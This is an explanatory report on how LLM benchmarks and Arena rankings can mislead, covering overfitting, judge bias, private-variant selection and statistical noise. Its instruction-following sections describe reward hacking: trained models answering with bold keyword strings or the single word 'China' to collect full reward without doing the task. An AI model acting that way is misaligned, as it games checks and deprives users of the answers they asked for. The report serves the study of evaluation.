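| Tülu 3 8B (before its final training stage) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
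| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench to overfitting, which means improving on a particular test without improving at the ability it is meant to measure. Some of the drop must have another cause, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Writing in alphabetical order, for example, is harder than avoiding commas.

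Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but had little effect on IFBench.

Even changing the numbers in an instruction affected the results. One group of models practised following constraints such as a maximum number of sentences, with limits between 20 and 40, then took a test with limits between 1 and 20. They did consistently worse than models that had practised with the test's range, although a model that understood the instruction should be able to follow it with either range.

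Some of the skill transferred. Tülu gained 19 points on IFBench, which contains none of the training constraints. Its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about word choice, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints. Training on more varied constraints helped, and so did attaching several to one prompt.

### Following the letter of an instruction

The same training made Tülu worse at conversation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by one to two points. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers to the requests with the constraints removed, it rated the original model higher than the trained one.

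In one of their examples, the prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day and asks how far it should cut its price to earn the most. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, and at least six highlighted sections. The model replied by repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price. That reply could satisfy the keyword and highlighting rules, and a program that checks only the constraints can't detect that the question is unanswered. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model collects the reward without doing the task.

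Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair this with a reward model that judges whether an answer is good overall. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if the answer passed some checks (V > 0) and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if it passed some checks but S is 7 or lower;
- V if it passed none.

A string of keywords now gets a lower reward than a proper answer that meets the same constraints. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell back to 30, only 4.5 points above where Tülu had started. The repair erased most of what the model had learned about new constraints, at least in this one run. The team suggests looking for better combinations.

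### The 2026 successors

Later benchmarks try to score the task as well as the constraints. In *LIFT*, a study from the company AI21 Labs, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) began by showing how far a model can neglect the task while satisfying the constraints. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. The reward reached its maximum, while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and then to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received a perfect reward.

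The LIFT-Bench benchmark asks a model to write a document from an outline. Each constraint applies to one section, which might have to be in German, use a certain word three times or explain how a tournament began. Programs check the first two kinds of constraint, and a judge model checks the content. A document that meets every formatting rule but has no meaningful content scores close to zero. LIFT-Train, a matching set of training tasks, uses the same scoring as its reward.

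Goldstein and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and LIFT-Train and gave both the same five tests. Other teams built AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which use human-written criteria.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
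| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train did not cause the collapse into one-word answers, which is a real advantage, and its median answer stayed above 380 words throughout. The researchers also point out that it raised scores on both outside tests, while IFTrain lowered them. But the gains were 0.9 and 0.3 points, compared with almost 40 points on LIFT-Bench itself. The model learned to do what its own reward measured and little else, the same pattern that IFBench exposed.

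LIFT-Train is also a case of judge-matched training, since Google's Gemma 4 31B judges content both in training and on the test. The team compared Gemma's verdicts with human labels on 305 answers. Gemma accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected, so some of the 40-point gain may come from answers that Gemma accepts but a person would reject.

LIFT-Bench is more useful for comparing current models that have not trained on it. Of 17 models tested, the open model Kimi K3 had the highest average, 0.90 out of 1, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 0.87 and GPT-5.5 with 0.84. The order changed with the format, and GPT-5.5 came first with 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section. When the constraints covered the whole response, as they do in IFEval, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Kimi K3 led with 0.84.

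Other successors rely on longer lists of criteria. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, and ComplexConstraints has 75 public prompts with 10 to 40. Experts wrote both. MOSAIC generates its 4,000 prompts automatically and attaches up to 20 constraints to each, but these cover only format, style and structure. Expert criteria can test whether an answer is good, but they are expensive to write, which limits how quickly a benchmark can be replaced after developers start training on it.

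### When practice is real improvement

Training on realistic requests is also how developers make assistants better. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A company that responded by training its model on more Russian would have raised its Arena score and given its Russian-speaking customers a better assistant. Likewise, people who ask for bullet points or a word limit benefit from a model that follows those instructions, even if it learned to do so by training for IFEval.

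The score alone is not enough to distinguish this from overfitting, because it rises either way. The most informative evidence is a new test of the same skill, with questions the developer could not have practised on. A different grader also helps, preferably people, since the model may have learned what the old grader tends to reward. Scores on unrelated tasks can show whether the training made the model worse at them. Someone should also read a sample of answers, which would have exposed the flower-shop reply at once.

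In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained an early version of Tülu 3 on 22,000 English instructions. Programs checked length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged constraints such as style. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and scores improved on most types of constraint that the training data did not cover. On the third turn of a multilingual, multi-turn test, the model's score rose from 40.3% to 54.0%, though the training used only single-turn English instructions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 78.8% to 83.4%.

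When the judge was removed and programs were the only source of reward, the model scored just 74.7% on IFEval. On CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints, it scored 59% instead of 72%.

Peng and colleagues concluded that the training leaves general abilities intact, but their AlpacaEval results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Their Tülu model's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but it had little room to fall because the model had not yet had the training that makes Tülu good at conversation. Pyatkin and colleagues started with a version that had, and its score dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. The two teams' set-ups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, both models ended up at about the same level, well below the 39.9 that Peng and colleagues measured for the finished Tülu 3. Peng and colleagues' other starting model, a version of Qwen trained on the output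 of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. Only a test on a finished assistant would show whether the method can teach precision without making a model that is good at conversation worse at it.

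## Do human votes give a more trustworthy ranking?

Developers of automatic benchmarks defend them by showing that they agree with human votes. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard gained credibility because they rank models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do, with rank correlations above 0.9. But if something other than quality affects Arena's ranking, a benchmark that matches it closely will contain the same error, and the match will look like evidence that the benchmark works.

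Human voting avoids some problems of automatic benchmarks. Visitors write their own questions, so there is no fixed list to leak, and they are unlikely to vote for a program that answers "Pick me!". People may also be less biased than judge models. Arena reported in September 2026 that judge models preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. But an Arena score also depends on who votes, which models the site shows them and which results developers let the public see.

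### From a vote to a score

A visitor to Arena types a request and sees two replies side by side, without the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation, vote for the better reply or declare a tie. The names appear only after the vote, and LMSYS counted only votes that people cast without seeing the names. Arena collected about 4,700 votes in its first week. In June 2026 it reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

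Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Since July 2025, it has capped the number of votes it counts on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of the total, and has dropped conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. In September 2025, it also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

A simple win rate would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that scores Arena-Hard, but on a different scale. If S_A and S_B are the scores of models A and B, then

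chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400)).

The number 400 comes from chess ratings and only sets the size of a point.

| Lead in points | Chance that voters prefer the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models that have never been matched directly, provided other models link them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it infers that A would beat C. The method assumes that preferences follow this pattern and that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Since July 2025 Arena has also given more weight to battles between models that appear rarely, so that the most frequent ones don't dominate the result.

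Every score contains some chance error, because different voters would have produced a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this error. For a model that faces well-matched opponents with known scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

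In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. According to the summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Meta had tested 27 private variants before a Llama 4 model appeared in second place on Arena's list. That entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the Maverick model that people could download.

Arena responded with a public statement, which Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced on 8 April. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers, added the downloadable version to the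 site and promised to tighten its policy.

The data-labelling company Surge AI gives an example of the experimental version's style. Asked "what time is it?", the model replied with bullet points, bold type and emojis, and avoided the question.

The votes may have been sound. People who saw the experimental Maverick did prefer it to most of its rivals. But the score belonged to a model that Meta had not released, and someone choosing a model from the list had no way to tell. More votes would have made the score more precise without correcting this mistake.

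### Private testing

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew attention to the testing that can precede such a launch. The study covered 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Its researchers also collected battles directly from the site between January and March 2025 to look for private variants, which are unreleased versions that developers test under an alias. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate list for models that read images.

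Arena published a score only if the developer released the model. A company could therefore test many versions and release only the one that voters liked best, leaving the other scores unpublished. The researchers suspected that companies had been doing this for some time. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November, and Google again, with another version of Gemini, on 21 November. Training a new model takes longer than a week, so Google probably had several versions ready, though this evidence is only circumstantial.

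They also objected that Arena distributed its traffic unevenly. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it, so more battles also mean more data. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. Private variants add to a company's share. Cohere received 5.9% of prompts with one variant in testing and 19.4% with three. The team's experiment in training a model on Arena data suggests that such prompts are valuable.

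Part of the dispute about data came from how the researchers counted open models. Arena objected to a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the site's activity, because the figure left out downloadable models such as Llama. Arena put the share at 40.9%. The revised paper's two shares for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the total. They still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. Arena shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way.

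Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

### How much does picking the best variant add?

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model under different aliases. Each copy gets its own voters, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, so the copies' scores will differ by chance. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring copy will look about 20 points better than it is. That would raise its apparent chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 53%.

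The gain shrinks as new people vote. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes, all of which the developer saw before choosing. New votes are not part of that choice, so they are as likely to be too low as too high. If Arena pools old and new votes, the average excess is

20 × old votes / (old votes + new votes).

After another 1,200 votes it is 10 points, and after another 10,800 it is 2. Arena could remove it immediately by ignoring the old votes.

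In its reply to the paper, Arena acknowledged that it used to list such models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. At that point the standard error is about 8 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 16 points too high. This excess would be largest at launch, when developers announce their rankings.

The 27 variants of a real model are not identical, and on other kinds of leaderboard their scores are not independent either. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied rankings in which all models answer the same questions. Related models tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and a developer has fewer separate chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. This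 correction should be smaller on Arena, where each variant has different voters and prompts.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen suggest asking how many hidden attempts it would take for a lead to lose its statistical support. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks free models on tests with answer keys, one third-place claim lost its support if the developer had tried three or more versions. Another claim, with a larger lead relative to chance error, kept its support under every adjustment they showed.

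The size of the effect on Arena became the main point of dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated it by simulation, and the revised version from May 2025 gives two results. According to the summary at the start of the section, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but according to the detailed account, testing 20 adds about 50. They cannot both be right, because more variants should produce a larger gain. The 50-point figure is next to the description of the method, so it is probably the corrected one. The conference abstract includes neither figure.

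Arena replied that the gain came from the researchers' own assumptions. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the original simulation used no votes and drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen. The revised paper describes generating battles and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which new votes would then erase.

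The arithmetic supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance produces with that many votes, so most of the spread in the researchers' simulation must represent real differences between variants.

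They also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, and the revised paper now reports them as roughly 21 points either way. With margins of that size, two copies of the same model would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, even though it was enough to put four other models between them in the ranking.

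Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena, with nine models ranked between them. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release. If they were equally good, a 38-point gap would occur only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one of them. New votes would not have erased that advantage.

### Where each side is right

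Arena is right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once it has thousands of votes, and that the identical copies show ordinary chance error. It is also right that developers can properly use a benchmark to choose their best model, since users benefit from getting the version that gives better answers.

The critics are right that even a small gain can change a ranking. The two Aya copies were only 17 points apart but had four models between them, so an 11-point gain in that part of the list would have moved a model up two or three places. The critics are also right that the public couldn't see how many versions a company had tried. Arena says its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording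 hadn't made this clear. The private testers that the team found included no academic laboratories.

Arena and the researchers both count the advantage of choosing among genuinely different versions, but Arena treats it as an improvement in the model, while the researchers treat it as a possible distortion. A company with 27 variants can pick the one that best suits Arena's voters, which a company that submits one model can't do. Which description fits depends on whether the voters' favourite is also the most useful version, and Arena's calculation of the luck involved doesn't measure that.

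In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that Arena's first response had not addressed cherry-picking. He proposed a footnote for each leading model giving the number of versions tested and their scores, so that readers could judge whether a developer had one lucky variant or several strong ones.

### Arena's current policy

Arena has since changed its rules but has not adopted Willison's footnote. The table compares the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026).

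| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | No. Arena shares these results only with the developer, who may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Remove the same share of commercial, downloadable and open-source models | No. Arena may retire models for reasons such as age or price |
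| Choose battles mainly to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with increases for new and leading models |
| Tell the public which models Arena has removed | Yes. Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena changed how it chooses battles fairly recently. In the September 2025 version, LMArena (2025) still said that a public model would appear more often if it had a high or uncertain score.

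Other rules respond more directly to the Llama 4 case. A developer can put a model on the public list shortly before releasing it, but must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. It must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the new one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or hide the result.

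Since September 2025, Arena has labelled models "preliminary" if they were tested privately before release, until they collect enough new votes. Its original proposal applied only to developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and required 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Readers can tell from the label that a score may still fall, but not how many versions the developer tried.

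### What voters reward

Even with honest entries and plenty of votes, Arena measures what its visitors prefer. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. To find out whether style was responsible, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

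log-odds that voters prefer A = (model term for A − model term for B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

Here γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. Comparing a 40-word answer with a 20-word one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 words with 500 gives 0.02. As in AlpacaEval's correction, the final ranking uses only the model terms.

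GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

Like AlpacaEval's correction, this one cannot fully separate length from the useful content that longer answers often contain. The team acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said randomised trials would measure the effect of style better. The effect may also differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

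Voters also tend to prefer a positive tone. In a later analysis, Arena counted the emojis in each answer and used a Google model to classify its tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's second place therefore came at least partly from its style.

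The judge models that Lukassen and colleagues tested often did the opposite, marking answers down for an emotional tone. Arena's voters also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. A benchmark can thus have a high rank correlation with Arena even when its judge and the voters disagree about particular kinds of answer.

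Human voters, like judge models, can also be swayed by the position of an answer. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### Do voters notice errors?

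A more serious worry is that voters may prefer an attractive answer that is wrong. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the voter preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* over one that placed it correctly.

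Two people in the MT-Bench study gave different verdicts 37% of the time when ties counted, so a disagreement rate of 52%, though higher, doesn't mean that 52% of the votes were mistakes. Surge sells a rival service, evaluation by its own workers, and it chose the two examples to illustrate its argument. The cake-pan vote is clearly wrong, but two examples cannot show how common such votes are.

Arena's own measurements are better evidence. In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality measure, which it calculates in four steps:

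1. A program picks battles at random and breaks each answer into individual claims, keeping those that someone could check on the web.
2. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true.
3. The program averages these probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A Bradley–Terry model fits one set of scores to both the human votes and the factual comparisons, with a default weight of 25% on the facts.

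An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false, so a model isn't punished for declining to guess. A model that never said anything useful would still do badly, because human votes have 75% of the weight.

The checks covered more than 2 million claims. In ordinary chat, 87% of claims were true. Models that voters preferred were slightly more accurate on average, but the connection was weak, and Arena concluded that the two measures capture largely different things. As Arena gave facts more weight, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped sharply. Visitors still see the ordinary ranking unless they turn on the factual adjustment.

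The measure averages over claims and treats them all alike, so an answer with nine correct minor details and one dangerous mistake can still score well. The fact-checker is also a system of AI models, so part of the adjusted ranking depends on an automatic grader. However, Arena calibrated the fact-checker against verified human annotations, and checking claims one by one may be easier for a machine than judging a whole answer.

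### Whose preferences does the ranking describe?

A single ranking also averages over people who want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in Arena data from 2023. They compared these with the overall ranking, using the Bradley–Terry method and Elo, the chess rating system that Arena originally used. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04, or almost no relationship, with Bradley–Terry.

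They interpret this as strong evidence that the general ranking fails most users. But the voters averaged 59 questions each, spread over about 20 models, so each model appeared in roughly six of a person's battles. That is too few to place a model reliably, and personal rankings would differ greatly from the overall one even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also gave different results from the same votes, which points to the same problem. People surely do have different preferences, but this study cannot show how much they matter.

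### When the votes are predictions

On 30 July 2026, Arena added an automatic stage to its human ranking. The new system, AutoEval, scores a new model before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which of two answers people will prefer. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from recent battles and uses the reward model's predictions in place of human votes. Arena labels the resulting score "AutoEval" and updates it as human votes arrive.

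To test AutoEval, Arena trained it on data up to April 2026 and applied it to models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. Arena says that neither AutoEval nor live voting can separate models within 5 points of each other.

That makes AutoEval useful for a quick first estimate, but its reward model learned from the same votes that favour long and cheerful answers and may reproduce those preferences. Its accuracy could also fall if developers began training their models to score well with it, as they did with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. If an automatic benchmark matches Arena on a model's release day, it may only be matching another automatic grader.

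## How often is first place a matter of noise or of how scores are combined?

Arena says its votes cannot separate models within 5 points of each other, but it still ranks one above the other. Part of the gap between any two neighbours on a leaderboard is luck in which questions or voters each model got. Another part can come from the formula that combines many results into one score.

### Margins on a fixed set of questions

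A benchmark's questions are a sample of everything people might ask. With another 805 requests of the same kind, every model on AlpacaEval would have had a slightly different win rate. Statisticians call this sampling error and measure it with the standard error. For a win rate p on n questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives a range called the 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of these ranges would contain the model's true win rate on questions of that kind.

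| Benchmark | Questions | Margin at a win rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | ± 3.5 points |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | ± 4.4 points |
| MT-Bench, if its questions decided a win rate | 80 | ± 11 points |

Halving a margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one point would take about 9,600. The formula slightly overstates the margin for AlpacaEval, which averages probabilities instead of counting wins. Arena-Hard's judge gives 1,000 verdicts, two per prompt with the answers in opposite orders, and a model that loses in one order will usually lose in the other. Treating all 1,000 as independent would therefore understate the margin, at 3.1 points.

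Margins of error shrink as scores approach 0 or 100%. For a score of 95% on 805 requests, the margin is about 1.5 points, five times Xwin-LM's 0.29-point lead over GPT-4.

When two entries are compared, both scores contain error. If the errors were unrelated, the margin of error on the gap between two AlpacaEval entries near 50% would be 4.9 points. The true margin is smaller because the entries answer the same requests, and a request on which the baseline did badly helps both. The published win rates aren't enough to calculate it, because that requires the results for each request.

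The top-scoring model on a list also tends to have been lucky, like the variant a developer picks as the best of many. If ten equally good models have scores with independent errors and a standard error of 1.8 points each, the first will lead the second by about one point on average.

MT-Bench averages ratings from 1 to 10, so its margin of error depends on how much a model's ratings vary. If they typically differ from their average by 2 points, the margin over 80 questions is about 0.4. That is small enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, which were about a point apart, but not two leading models 0.1 apart. Each of the eight categories has only ten questions, which raises the margin to about 1.2, so a claim to be best at MT-Bench's mathematics questions means very little.

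These margins cover only chance in which questions were chosen. A judge that gives higher scores to long answers will do so on the next set of questions too, so a longer test gives a more precise score with the same bias.

### Arena's top ten

The table shows Arena's general ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026, as reprinted in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology news site. The fifth column comes from Arena's win-probability formula.

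| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Chance that voters prefer the leader | Place if overlapping intervals tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51% | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52% | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52% | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 53% | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53% | 3 |
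| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53% | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 54% | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 54% | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 54% | 4 |

The last column ranks the models by a rule that Arena has used to allow for chance, described in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A model's place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. By the rounded figures, four models share first place and five share third.

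That rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap is probably real. A more direct check takes the square root of the sum of the two margins squared. For Carbon and Muse Wonder this gives √(10² + 6²), or 11.7 points, which is less than their gap of 15. By this check only Argon, 7 points behind, is still statistically tied with Carbon. But the check assumes that the two models were chosen before anyone saw the scores, and the top model has probably been lucky, so the cautious rule may be better for judging a claim to first place.

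A real lead can also be too small to matter. Argon led the IT之家 list for mid-October with 1525 ± 9, and the next five models scored between 1507 and 1501. Its lead over the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, was 18 ± 12 points, so it was probably more than luck. But with that lead, voters would prefer Argon to Opus about 53% of the time. Someone comparing the two models privately would need about 1,400 votes to confirm a difference of that size.

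New models have few votes, so their leads are the least certain. On Arena's separate list for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 23 points in mid-November, 1838 to 1815, which IT之家 called a clear advantage. But Fable 5.2 had only 1,215 votes, and the margin of error on its lead was 24 points. Two weeks later it had 2,159 votes and led by 2 points.

Unequal numbers of votes can also make some rating formulas less accurate. Michigan Engineering (2025) reports that when a University of Michigan study compared several formulas, Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, was the most consistent when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and otherwise could make a newer model look stronger than it was. On the November list, Claude Opus 4.6 has about 20 times as many votes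 as Carbon.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues, who work at MIT and IBM, wanted to know how few votes hold a leader in place. They took 57,477 votes that Arena's operators had published and searched for the smallest group whose removal would change the top model. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and find the two models on either side of the line, such as first and second place.
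2. Estimate for each vote how much the gap between the two models would change without it.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model again to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step is exact, so every reversal they report is real. The search can still miss reversals, because some votes matter only in combination.

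Removing two votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the one in second place had lost to two far weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Without those two losses, it moved into first. The scoring formula gives such upsets great weight. If a model is expected to beat an opponent 90% of the time, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win does.

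One of the two voters had asked how to make Python code that others can install, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time. The voters may have had reasons to choose the other answer, but Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that they may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

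| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
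| MT-Bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The basketball result suggests that the fragility comes from close competition at the top and has little to do with AI. Rankings by judge models were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings by people.

### Why this differs from sampling error

A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if a different random group of people had voted. Huang and colleagues instead keep the actual votes and search for the most damaging ones to remove. Nothing in ordinary voting would single out the two votes they found. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other eight rankings, the leader stayed the same every time.

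Removing a random 1% of votes normally shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. First place changed in 23 trials, so the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 must have been smaller than that, and they were practically tied. The two-vote result shows this tie vividly, but a confidence interval would have shown it too.

The team tested whether allowing for chance solves the problem. With the rule that lets overlapping intervals tie, it took 29 votes instead of 2 to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. Twenty-nine is still few, but any rule with a cut-off will have some model close to it. The team also deleted every battle involving the second-place model, which left the leader with a weaker rival, and it then took 38 votes to change the leader. With the second to fifth models removed, it took 63.

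The tiny percentages somewhat exaggerate how fragile first place is, because most votes on Arena compare other models and barely affect the top two. By the Bradley–Terry formula, removing about 85 of Carbon's wins against equal opponents would erase its 7-point lead on the November list. Those wins are 2% of Carbon's own votes, but only about 0.0001% of the 82 million votes that Arena had reported by June. As Arena grows, the same number of votes becomes a smaller share of the total, so the ranking looks more fragile even if the leaders are no closer together.

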